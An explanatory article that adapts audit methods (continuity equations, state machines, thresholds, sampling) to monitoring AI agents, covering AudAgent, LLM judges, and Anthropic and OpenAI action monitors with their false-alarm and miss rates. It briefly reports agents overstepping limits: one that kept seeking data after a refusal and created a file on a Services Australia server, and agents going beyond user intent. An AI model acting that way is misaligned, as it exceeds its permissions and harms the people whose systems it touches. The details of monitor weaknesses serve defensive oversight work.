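Vasarhelyi gave an example from billing. Dollars billed should equal the value of invoices received, minus the value of those that failed the software's tests for bad data, minus any increase or plus any decrease in the value of invoices held back. Suppose that invoices worth $10.0 million arrive, $0.2 million fail the tests, and the value of invoices held back rises from $0.5 million to $0.8 million. The company should bill 10.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = $9.5 million. If it bills $9.1 million, $0.4 million went missing between arrival and billing, though the equation doesn't show where.

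To locate the loss, auditors need an equation for each stage. Vasarhelyi divided the billing of long-distance calls into seven steps, from handling the magnetic tapes on which other telephone companies sent their call records to printing the bills. The natural unit to count changes along the way, from tapes to datasets, then to messages and minutes of calling, then to dollars, and finally to printed bills. A transition ratio converts the count at one stage into the count at the next, and a stability ratio gives the expected variation. If two million minutes normally produce about $300,000 in charges, the transition ratio is $0.15 a minute. If the ratio has stayed within 3% of that for a year, a day on which two million minutes produce $240,000 needs an explanation. The auditor also knows that the problem arose when the software priced the calls.

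Accountants call such relations continuity equations. RAW, a website for accounting research at Rutgers University, lists several types, ranging from reconciliations to empirical relations between a company's main performance indicators. The billing equation is a reconciliation, so any difference in it means something is missing or wrong. An empirical relation holds only on average. In an example from one of Vasarhelyi's slides, sales should change by 2.7 times any increase in marketing cost, give or take 12%, so an extra $100,000 of marketing should bring between $237,600 and $302,400 in sales. A result outside that range could be due to fraud or, just as easily, to a competitor's price cut. Relations at this level serve as coarse alarms for major trouble where nobody has better measurements.

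Many business processes also involve a delay, because goods arrive days after someone orders them. Suppose a warehouse finds from past data that about 60% of the boxes ordered on one day arrive the next day and 30% the day after that. The expected number of receipts today is

*R* = 0.6 × (yesterday's orders) + 0.3 × (orders of the day before).

With 900 boxes ordered yesterday and 1,000 the day before, *R* = 540 + 300 = 840. The auditors obtain the two coefficients by regression, choosing the values that would have predicted past receipts with the smallest total squared error. The remaining errors are called residuals. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, is 40 boxes. If the residuals follow the normal bell curve, receipts on 95% of ordinary days fall within 1.96 × 40, or about 78 boxes, of the prediction. The band therefore runs from about 762 to 918. If the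 warehouse records 700 boxes, the check raises an exception. The cause could be a broken-down lorry, a delivery that a clerk forgot to record, or theft.

A more careful thief might take only 30 boxes a day, a loss smaller than an ordinary day's error, and the daily check would not find it. Over 20 working days the loss comes to 600 boxes. If the daily errors are independent, the standard deviation of the 20-day total is 40 × √20, or about 179, and the 95% band extends about 351 on either side of the expected total. The loss falls outside that band, so the monthly total reveals the theft, though three weeks later than a more sensitive daily check might have. Splitting the figures by location can also reveal a loss that the total hides. If the 840 boxes come through four similar loading docks whose errors are independent, each dock has a standard deviation of 20. A loss of 60 boxes at one dock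 is three standard deviations there but only one and a half in the total. No single level of detail is best, so auditors with the resources should run the same equation at several.

An equation fitted to bad data gives bad predictions. If the thief was already stealing when the auditors estimated the coefficients, their predictions already allow for the theft. Errors in the orders later fed into the equation can also cause false exceptions. Suppose a clerk enters yesterday's 900 boxes as 9,000. The equation now predicts 5,700 boxes for today, so the true figure of 840 looks like a large shortfall. Tomorrow the wrong entry moves to the second term. If today's orders are 950, the equation predicts 570 + 2,700 = 3,270 boxes, when the right answer is again 840. The one error has produced false exceptions on two days, and it may have hidden a real one. If the auditors correct the entry before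 the next prediction, they prevent the second false exception. An auditor who comes once a year can't do this, so daily checking does more than speed up the old method.

Vasarhelyi drew related lessons from a project on continuity equations at HCA, the Hospital Corporation of America. The models had to adapt to current circumstances, they could work on individual transactions as well as totals, and software might correct some errors automatically. Automatic correction needs caution, because software that replaces an unusual figure with the predicted one removes evidence of theft as well as typing errors. The program should keep the original figure beside the corrected one and use the corrected one only for prediction.

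The equations also take a lot of work to build. For a project on performance indicators at Procter & Gamble, which had facilities in over 160 countries, researchers had developed 16 models of inventory and sales and were still testing them. Each agent task would need similar models, and agent tasks vary far more than deliveries to a warehouse. Suppose research tasks take an agent 40 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 60. Even if the counts followed a bell curve, the 95% band would extend to about 158 calls, and an agent could break into a server in far fewer. A new version of the AI model may also halve the average overnight, making the old coefficients obsolete. Statistical expectations will probably work best for agents that do the same narrow job thousands of times a day, such as processing refunds.

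### Rules about the order of events

Some norms, such as "no payment before approval", restrict the order of events that are each acceptable on their own. A finite automaton, or state machine, can check such norms. It is a simple program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them when certain events occur. The auditors start one for each payment request, in the state "unapproved".

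| Current state | Manager approves | Someone changes amount or payee | Agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Approved | Unapproved | Violation |
| Approved | Approved | Unapproved | Paid |
| Paid | Paid | Violation | Violation |

If an agent submits a request for $500, a manager approves it and the agent pays, the state machine moves from "unapproved" to "approved" to "paid". If the agent changes the amount to $5,000 after the approval, the machine returns to "unapproved", and paying at that point is a violation. Paying the same request twice is also a violation. The machine's current state contains all the information about past steps that the check requires, so the machine never rereads the trajectory and can follow thousands of requests with very little computation. It can also check a call before the agent's software carries it out.

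A state machine can check a norm reliably only if the events it receives are reliable. The "manager approves" event has to come from the approval system's own record, or the agent could report it and so approve its own payments. Some norms require more memory than a handful of states. A daily spending limit, for example, requires a running total, which a short program can keep just as easily.

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that builds such machines from privacy policies, the documents in which companies explain what they do with personal data. The tool runs beside an agent on the user's device so that the user can see whether the agent follows the policy. It represents a policy as a list of data types, each with four conditions, and records matching facts while the agent works.

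| Element | Example from OpenAI's policy | What AudAgent records during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Location, such as an IP address | The type of personal data found in the text |
| Collection | From use of the services | "Direct" if the user supplied it, "indirect" if it came through a tool |
| Purpose | More accurate responses | "Relevant" if the data appear again later in the task, otherwise "irrelevant" |
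| Disclosure | Hosting and customer-support companies | The name of the tool or service that receives the data |
| Retention | Up to 30 days, for chats | The time between collection and a later appearance |

Suppose a user gives an agent an email address and asks it to send a welcome message, and the job takes three seconds. Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft that finds personal data in text, detects the address. AudAgent then labels it as direct, relevant, disclosed to Gmail and retained for three seconds. The policy may mention only "contact information", so AudAgent consults a graph of data types that lists email addresses as a kind of contact information. Each data type has its own automaton, with states for data the agent has collected, processed and disclosed. Each new label advances the automaton, and AudAgent checks the move against the policy's conditions. Presidio takes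 under a tenth of a second on average to process a text of moderate length, so the checks can keep pace with the agent.

Language models translate the rules and expectations into a formal version once, before the agent starts. An ordinary program then runs the checks. This lets a person read and correct the formal version before anyone relies on it, and it means the same event always gets the same verdict.

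Using the tool, Zheng and colleagues also found that many policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. Many agents, including ones powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process such numbers through outside tools. AudAgent blocks these operations even when the policy permits them, since an accurate check against a weak policy would let them through.

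### Norms that resist formalisation

AudAgent's labels for purpose and retention are weaker than they look, and both weaknesses come from the norms rather than the programming. Privacy policies often give purposes such as "to provide and improve our services", which could cover nearly anything. Zheng and colleagues judged it impractical to infer detailed purposes from an agent's actions, so AudAgent only checks whether the agent used the data later in the task. If an agent sends a passport number to a tool that doesn't need it, that counts as use, and AudAgent labels the number "relevant". The disclosure condition may still catch the transfer if the policy doesn't allow that recipient. For retention, AudAgent measures how long data keep reappearing in the agent's activity, while the policy concerns how long a company stores them. If a provider keeps an address on its servers for a year and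 never sends it back, AudAgent will still record a retention time of three seconds.

In both cases, the designers replaced a norm they couldn't test with a similar one they could. This is often reasonable, and auditors do it too, but the check's name should describe what it tests. AudAgent's purpose check, for example, could fairly be called "no unused personal data."

In the Medicare case, the norm is that a research agent should not keep trying to get data after a website has refused it. This norm can be split into parts, as Siemens split its audit steps. A program can check whether the server refused a request, because web servers return standard codes for refusals, and whether the agent then sent more requests to the same server. An automaton could enter a "refused" state after the refusal and raise an exception on, say, the third further request. This would flag many innocent runs, because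 agents often retry after a fault or move on to a public page of the same site. Someone or something still has to read the later requests to judge whether they were an attempt to get around the refusal.

That reader is increasingly a language model acting as a judge. It receives the norm in plain words, along with the trajectory or a summary of it, and returns a verdict or a score. A judge needs no table of states and can handle words such as "reasonable", but it makes mistakes. When Nagarajan and colleagues tested a small model with narrative ledgers on norms that combined several facts, it ranked a compliant run as more suspicious than a violating one in about 22% of pairs, counting ties as half. That is accurate enough to help decide which runs a person should read first, but much too inaccurate for a verdict.

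Even this figure may overstate the judges' accuracy. Scripts supplied the correct answers, so the test included only norms that a sufficiently careful programmer could have formalised. Nobody can measure accuracy this way for a norm like "the agent should not be unreasonably persistent", because informed people would disagree about some of the runs. The best available standard for such norms is probably how often the judge agrees with experienced reviewers, compared with how often the reviewers agree with each other.

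Several judges can vote. AudAgent does this when it translates a policy, and keeps an entry only if enough models found it in the same passage. Zheng and colleagues worked out how much confidence a vote should give. Suppose that *M* models judge independently whether an entry belongs in the policy, that each is right with probability α, and that *m* of them vote yes. If the entry was as likely as not to belong before the vote, the probability that it does belong is

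1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2*m* − *M*)).

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three vote in favour, the exponent is 2. Since (0.2/0.8)² is 1/16, the probability is 16/17, or about 94%.

The formula needs care when applied to agent runs. Violations are rare, so the starting assumption of even odds fails. If one run in a hundred breaks the norm, the odds before the vote are 1 to 99. The same three votes out of four multiply them by 16, which gives 16 to 99, a probability of only about 14%. The models may also not be independent. Zheng and colleagues concede that different models can share training data, but think independence is a useful approximation because models do give different answers to the same question. This is weak support, because models can differ on many easy questions and still make the same mistake on an ambiguous clause, where the vote matters most. If four models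 always agreed, a unanimous vote would be only as reliable as one model's answer, at 80%. The suggestion to estimate each model's accuracy by comparing its answers with the result of the vote has the same problem, since a mistake that all the models share would count as a correct answer.

Smaller questions help the judge. "Did the server refuse access to this data?" and "Did the agent then look for the same data by another route?" leave less room for error than "Did the agent behave properly?", and a reviewer can check each answer against the log. If the judge keeps getting one of these questions right, a developer can often write a script to answer it instead, so less of the norm needs a judge over time.

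### A substitute for the balance

A developer can create a check for an agent's trajectory that is similar to the balance in double-entry bookkeeping, although trajectories don't have one built in. A system's state before a run, plus the changes recorded in the log, should equal its state afterwards.

Suppose an agent works on a copy of a company's program files. The monitor compares snapshots taken at the start and end of the run and finds that 14 files differ, but the tool log records edits to only 12. The monitor can flag the other two as exceptions without anyone having written a norm about them or guessed what the agent might do. The same check works for a bank account, a customer database or a list of user permissions. It is a reconciliation, like the AT&T billing equation, so it needs no coefficients from past data and still works when the model is replaced by a new version. It does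 require that nothing else changes the files during the run, or that the monitor has a record of any other changes.

Like double entry, this relation cannot detect a wrong action that the log records correctly. If the agent wrongly deletes a customer's account and the log contains the deletion, everything still balances. The reconciliation shows that the log is complete, and the other checks can then test the actions it records.

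Reads are harder to reconcile than writes because copying confidential data leaves the original unchanged, so the monitor needs a count of what passed through the connection. If all of an agent's internet traffic goes through one gateway that the agent cannot alter, each request at the gateway should match a tool call in the log, and the volume of data that left should roughly match what those calls contained. In the Medicare breach, the agent also created a file on a server belonging to Services Australia, so only Services Australia could have taken the snapshots. A gateway record is the closest equivalent to a second entry that OpenAI could have kept on its own.

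## Setting the threshold for an exception

Someone has to decide how large a difference from a continuity equation, or a score from a language model acting as a judge, must be before a person reviews it. If this threshold is too low, false alarms use up the reviewers' time, and if it is too high, violations get through. Accountants have mostly set thresholds by custom or by trial and error, although since the 1960s they have also had a method based on the costs of each kind of mistake.

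### Money limits and materiality

Accountants usually start with materiality. An error is material if it could change a decision by someone who relies on the accounts, such as an investor or a bank. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, so for a company that earns $20 million before tax, an error of $1 million is material. The limit for a single payment has to be much lower because errors add up. If a company makes 200 false payments of $6,000 each, it loses $1.2 million, though each payment is far below $1 million. Auditors might therefore examine every payment above $50,000 and cover the rest with samples and totals.

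Auditors also consider the kind of error. A $5,000 bribe can matter more than a $500,000 typing mistake, because it is illegal and casts doubt on everything else the people involved have signed.

For agents, the kind of error usually matters more than the amount. The small test file that OpenAI's agent created on the Medicare server had no dollar value, but creating it was serious because an outsider should not have been able to write there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale that could replace a money limit. It rates the harm in a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale rates how explicitly the user asked for the action. A developer could, for example, review anything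 that scores 7 or above for harm and that the user had not clearly requested.

### Bands around an expected figure

Accountants call the difference between an actual and a planned cost a variance. The simplest rule is to investigate any variance above a fixed percentage. In a dissertation on variance control, Koehler described 10% as the commonly used cut-off and tested it against several statistical rules, all of which gave significantly better control. This is probably because a fixed percentage doesn't account for how much a cost normally varies. An electricity bill that swings by 15% with the weather will keep triggering exceptions, while a normally fixed rent could rise by 9% without triggering one. A band based on the usual variation, like the one for the warehouse's deliveries, avoids both problems.

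A statistical band doesn't reflect whether a review is worthwhile. A 95% band flags one ordinary day in 20, so a company that tracks 100 figures this way will get about five false alarms a day.

One remedy is to wait for repeated exceptions before raising an alarm. Best, Singh and Halliday (2023), in *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, interviewed six experienced assurance professionals in Australia about continuous controls monitoring (CCM). One interviewee suggested that a single exception might not justify an alarm but that more than three months of exceptions might. Another question from the interviews was whether a control with a target of 95% compliance should raise an alarm if it consistently achieves 94%.

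Whether 94% compliance signals a problem when the target is 95% depends on the number of cases. If the control covers 200 payments a month, the target allows 10 exceptions, and a month at 94% has 12. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1, so two extra exceptions could easily be chance. Over a year at the same rate, there are 144 exceptions where the target allows 120, and the standard deviation is about 10.7. The gap of 24 is more than twice that, so the control has probably slipped below its target. Waiting for such a pattern makes sense for missing signatures, but not for break-ins, where one case is enough to require a response.

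### Why several limits together are hard to tune

Companies rarely have just one limit. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a purchasing system with four rules, which flag payments above $50,000, suppliers less than two years old, contracts awarded without competing bids, and suppliers in tax havens. A legitimate $75,000 computer purchase from a start-up breaks the first two rules. A payment of $49,999 to a 25-month-old supplier in the Cayman Islands looks more suspicious but breaks neither, so only the other two rules can catch it.

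The total number of exceptions depends on how much the rules overlap. Suppose each of the four rules flags 2,000 of 100,000 payments. The auditors get 2,000 exceptions if the rules all flag the same payments and 8,000 if they never overlap. If the rules are independent, the total is 100,000 × (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 7,760. Raising one limit removes only payments that no other rule flags, so even a large increase may barely reduce the total.

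Svanberg and colleagues conclude that auditors have to set the limit by trial and error. If a $50,000 limit gives 10,000 exceptions, they can try $75,000, but they have to run the system again to find out how many remain. This seems a small burden today, because a program can rerun last year's payments overnight under dozens of limits. Two other problems are harder to solve. First, a limit chosen using last year's payments becomes out of date as the business grows and prices change. A general price rise of 20% pushes every payment between about $41,700 and $50,000 over the $50,000 limit. Second, a payment that breaks a rule gets the same flag whether it is probably innocent or almost certainly false, so auditors who have time for 500 reviews cannot tell which 500 to choose.

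### How rare violations swamp a check

Even a single, well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare enough. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent items that the check flags. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the share of all items that are violations and raise an exception. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are compliant but still raise one.

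Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are violations, and a monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 compliant actions. Reviewers would receive about 10,100 exceptions, of which 0.9% are real. At five minutes per exception, they would spend about 840 hours finding 90 violations. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, they would receive about 190 exceptions, 47% of them real, and finish in about 16 hours.

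Better recall would barely help the reviewers. If the first monitor caught all 100 violations, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For at least half the exceptions to be real, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than about *r* × *b*, which is 0.009% here. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions exceeds that limit by a factor of more than 100.

Accountants have seen the same arithmetic in practice. Svanberg and colleagues cite a project on duplicate payments in a US county in which only 7 of 6,980 exceptions were real, a precision of 0.1%.

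### A threshold on probability in the Swedish pension register

Svanberg and colleagues tried to give auditors direct control over the number of exceptions. They worked with SPV, the Swedish agency that manages occupational pensions for more than 1.1 million current and former government employees. About 250 employers report to SPV each month, and when a job ends they must give the date and one of 20 reasons. Some employers forget, so people can remain registered as employees for years after they leave. SPV's auditors had no practical way to search for these cases.

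The data covered 131,039 people, with more than 130 facts about each, such as salary, type of contract and employer. As examples of errors, the researchers used 6,538 records, about 5% of the total, in which someone had later added or removed a job's end date. They trained a model using XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the prediction errors of the trees before it. The model gives each record a probability of containing an error. The researchers divided the records into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

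The auditors can then set the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising it increases precision and lowers recall. The error and exception counts in every row of the table except the last are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Errors found | Exceptions to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 4,600 | 17,600 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 3,300 | 9,300 |
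| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2,300 | 4,900 |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1,900 | 3,600 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1,177 | 1,612 |

At a threshold of 0.5, 435 of the 1,612 exceptions were false alarms. The 73% is the precision, although the article at one point describes it as the share of errors found. The model found 18% of the labelled errors and missed more than 5,300. If auditors lowered the threshold to 0.1, they would find about 3,400 more errors but have to review about 16,000 more records, so only about one in five of the extra reviews would find an error.

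The figures also suggest that the model's probabilities were about right. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20 adds about 4,400 exceptions and 1,000 errors, so about 24% of the records in that range contained an error. An auditor can weigh a probability against a cost only if about one in five records scored 0.2 contains an error.

Another method, SHAP, shows the auditor how much each fact about a record raised or lowered its probability of being an exception. A high salary or working for one authority made an exception more likely. Employees of another authority were less likely to have errors in their records, which suggests that that authority reports more reliably. An auditor who sees that most of the exceptions come from one employer can telephone that employer instead of checking each record.

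The labels are the study's main weakness because they cover only errors that someone had already found and corrected. Svanberg and colleagues think these are probably a small part of the total. Some of the 435 false alarms may be real errors that nobody has corrected, which would make the true precision higher than 73%. The recall is also an unreliable guide to the whole register, because the model learned from the kinds of error people tend to notice and could be much worse at finding the rest.

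They advise against the method where errors make up less than 0.5% of the records, and recommend at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%. They consider fraud, at under 0.01% of transactions, too rare for it. The hypothetical agents above break rules in 0.01% of their actions, one-fiftieth of the 0.5% limit, so their developer probably can't train a monitor on real violations alone. The developer could instead invent examples or rely on a language model's general knowledge of what misconduct looks like, but either choice makes it harder to know whether a score of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance of a violation.

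### When a review is worth its cost

The table lets auditors choose any number of exceptions, but they still need a reason to prefer one number. Accountants had studied this question for ordinary costs long before continuous auditing. Lee (1988) dates the work to a 1961 paper by Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke. *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* (1967) pointed out that the statistical procedures other writers had proposed left out both the cost of an investigation and the benefit of finding and correcting the cause. It showed how to include them.

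In its simplest form, the rule compares two amounts. Let *p* be the probability that an item is a real violation, *c* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the loss that a review avoids if the violation is real. The expected benefit of a review is *pL*, so a review is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c*/*L*.

If SPV spends $20 on each review and saves $100 by correcting an error, the threshold should be 20/100, or 0.2, which gives the auditors about 9,300 records to review. Svanberg and colleagues had no figures for either amount, so they could not say which row of their table was best for SPV.

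One threshold is enough if the ratio of review cost to preventable loss is similar for every violation. Agents can do very different amounts of harm, so monitoring them usually requires several thresholds. Suppose a review costs $20 whatever the action. If a timely review would prevent a leak of customer data that would cost $200,000, the threshold is 0.01%. If it would prevent an edit to the wrong test file, which takes $100 of work to repair, the threshold is 20%. With a single threshold of 1%, reviewers would not check a possible leak with a probability of 0.5%, even though the $20 review has an expected benefit of $1,000. They would, however, check a possible wrong edit with a probability of 5%, where the expected benefit is only $5.

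*L* should include only the loss that the review can still prevent. A reviewer who learns of a leak the next morning cannot undo it, but may stop the agent from leaking more. If preventing further leaks is worth $20,000, the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If more items pass the threshold than reviewers have time to read, the cost of each review also includes the benefit of the one it displaces. The threshold should then rise until reviewers can read every item that passes it, or until the company hires more of them.

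The formula changes slightly when the choice is whether to block an action rather than whether to review it. A review costs the same whether or not the item is innocent, but blocking does unnecessary harm only if the action was legitimate. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, apply this to AI models that review patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. If accepting a bad patch costs *A* and rejecting a good one costs *R*, the expected cost of accepting is *pA* and that of rejecting is (1 − *p*)*R*. The reviewer should reject when

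*p* ≥ *R*/(*A* + *R*).

If accepting a bad patch is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold for an exception is a 0.5 probability that the patch is bad. If accepting a bad patch is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.091.

Kudum and colleagues tested giving these costs to AI models in their instructions and letting the models decide. They used four models, from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and OpenAI, and 720 patches. Each of 360 software problems had one patch that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed. The models gave a probability that each patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. The costs should affect only the decision, since they give no information about the patch's quality.

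When the instructions changed from equal costs to a ten-to-one ratio, the probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, some up and some down. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency, because the models also gave different probabilities when given identical instructions twice. The additional movement was 2.0 to 6.8 points, and for DeepSeek's model it could have been chance. There was also direct evidence that the threshold influenced the estimates. In one group of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave the exact threshold from its instructions as its probability 37 times, but it never gave that number in 80 matching cases where the instructions didn't include the threshold.

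With a penalty of 10 points for each bad patch accepted and 1 point for each good patch rejected, a reviewer that rejected everything would lose 1 point per software problem. The models given these penalties lost between 1.4 and 3.7. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities the same models had given under equal penalties and applied the threshold of 0.091 in ordinary code. The losses fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. This is a clear reason to have a monitor output only a probability and to keep the penalties in a separate program. However, the models were still not useful at that threshold, since they accepted at most 2.25% of the patches and did no better than rejecting them all.

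### False alarms over a long task

An auditor usually judges one payment at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and each can trigger a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate per action is *f* and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a clean task of *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1% per action, a monitor flags 39% of clean tasks with 500 actions.

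| False-alarm rate per action | Clean tasks flagged, 50 actions | Clean tasks flagged, 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 87% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. If a monitor wrongly flags one way of copying files, it will probably do so every time the agent copies files that way. Clustering puts the same number of false alarms into fewer tasks, so the formula probably overstates how many clean tasks a monitor flags.

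Two companies published figures in 2026 for monitors of their own agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks actions before they run. Simple rules first let through harmless actions, such as reading a file. A language model then gives a quick yes or no on the rest, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

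The second stage also let more violations through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the whole monitor could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 500 checked actions would have two false alarms on average. That would be intolerable if each one stopped the task until a person arrived. In Anthropic's design, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and tries another approach, and the monitor calls a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, the threshold for blocking an action can be much lower than the threshold for calling a person.

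OpenAI's monitor for its coding agent, Codex, reviews actions that would leave the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can act without asking for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a review. The monitor approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

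The same seven denials are about 1% of the actions reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. Anyone comparing monitors has to check which denominator a published rate uses. For a task with 500 actions in total, the 0.07% rate applies, and about 30% of such tasks would have at least one denial if denials were independent.

Neither figure is quite a false-alarm rate. Trębacz and colleagues tested the monitor on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right. Anthropic later hired 1,053 paid testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session, and the testers approved it 86% of the time. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so OpenAI's engineers may well be more careful. Still, some of the 0.9% were probably correct denials, so the real false-alarm rate on those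 requests is likely lower.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a denial. It does not separate correct denials from incorrect ones, so the figure does not measure the monitor's accuracy.

### Who may change a threshold

People outside the team that builds an agent can also be tempted to loosen its monitor. Best and colleagues recall that the internal IT auditors at Siemens worried that auditors would ignore alarms or switch them off, especially when a system was new. Users of coding agents do something similar. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed any command. Another 43% had rules with almost the same effect, such as one that allows any program written in Python. Each rule saved its author some clicking, but together the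 rules removed most of the control. Anthropic's monitor now ignores such broad rules while it is running.

Companies can also stop users from changing some settings. An administrator can fix the default mode for a whole organisation, turn the monitor off, or add actions that it must refuse even when a user asks for them. The monitor's standard rules forbid an agent to change its own permissions. These measures control who can change a setting, but the company still needs a record of what changed and why.

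When the monitor is a language model, that record has to include the model's version and instructions as well as the numerical threshold. The two stages of Anthropic's monitor use the same model and the same information. They differ in a final instruction, which tells the first stage to lean towards blocking and the second to reason carefully, and the false-alarm rate falls from 8.5% to 0.4%. Someone who edits one sentence of a monitor's instructions may therefore move the threshold without realising it. A new version of the model can also move it, since it may give a score of 0.3 where the old one gave 0.2. A log of the numerical threshold alone would not show either change.

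Best and colleagues recommend a named owner for each test, and some of their interviewees tracked alarms as tickets in an IT fault-reporting system. Threshold changes could go through the same system. Suppose a team wants to raise the threshold for file deletions from 0.5% to 2%. The owner first runs both settings on last month's stored trajectories and finds that exceptions would fall from 400 to 90, but the monitor would miss two of the ten violations it had caught. The ticket records these results, the reason for the change, the date, the exact instructions and the model version, and someone outside the team approves or refuses the change.

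The monitor should also keep the scores of actions that fall below the threshold. If it stores only exceptions, nobody can later work out what a stricter setting would have caught. With all the scores, an auditor who doubts the threshold change for file deletions can list every action that scored between 0.5% and 2% since the date on the ticket and read some of them.

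## Sampling and planted tests: measuring what the monitor misses

Reading some of the actions below a threshold is a kind of audit sampling, and what an auditor can conclude from it depends on how they pick the actions. Reviewers who read only flagged items can measure a monitor's precision but not its recall, because the violations it missed are among the items they didn't read. To estimate those misses, an auditor can read a random sample of unflagged items, or plant violations and count how many the monitor catches.

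### How many items an auditor has to read

An attribute sample is a random sample used to test for a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a payment has a second approval. Every payment has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can draw conclusions about payments that nobody read. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, reviewed the sampling methods of the seven firms in its top tier and called sampling a fundamental tool, since auditors can rarely test a whole population.

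Suppose a share *p* of all items are violations. The chance that one random item is innocent is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random items are all innocent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation needs this figure to be no more than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of items that are violations | Items to read | Hours, at five minutes each |
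|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 |

For rare violations, the required sample size is close to 3/*p*. The size of the file hardly matters, so 2,995 items are enough whether the company made 100,000 payments or 100 million. A sample of about 60 will usually reveal a control that fails one time in 20, but it will probably miss a much rarer fraud.

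### Drawing by value

Auditors who care more about money than the number of mistakes often use monetary-unit sampling, in which larger amounts are more likely to be drawn. Caseware's *Sample selection*, the documentation for an audit program, describes the method as a random starting point followed by selections at a fixed monetary interval. Suppose the invoices total $10 million and the auditor wants 100 draws, which makes the interval $100,000. If the random start is $37,000, the auditor adds up the invoices in order and takes the one containing the 37,000th dollar, then the one containing the 137,000th, and so on. An invoice for $100,000 or more always gets picked, while one for $5,000 has a 5% chance.

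If all 100 draws are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the recorded dollars, or $300,000, are false. The method is much worse at catching amounts that are too low. An invoice recorded at a tenth of its value is only a tenth as likely to be drawn as it should be, and an invoice missing from the file can't be drawn at all.

Most agent actions have no monetary value, but a developer could weight them by estimated harm, so that deleting a database is more likely to be sampled than editing a scratch file. *Optimized Audit with Risk based Sampling*, a study of audits of European Union regional and social funds, also uses a model trained on past audits to estimate the probability that each item is wrong. An item's chance of selection then depends on that probability multiplied by its value.

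These weights need not bias the estimate, because the auditor knows them and can count an item that had a 1-in-50 chance of selection as 50 items. A poor risk model makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate stays right on average as long as every item had some chance of selection. Even the scratch-file edits therefore need a small weight above zero.

### The promise to check everything

Continuous auditing was supposed to make sampling unnecessary. Alan Anderson, who directed a research project on audit data analytics run by Rutgers University and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), promised to move away from it. The Progressive Accountant quotes him as saying, "We can deal with 100 percent of transactions." Trade magazines still make this case. Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling?* (2025) contrasts testing 100 selected invoices with testing every invoice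 for correct tax, approval limits and consistent account codes.

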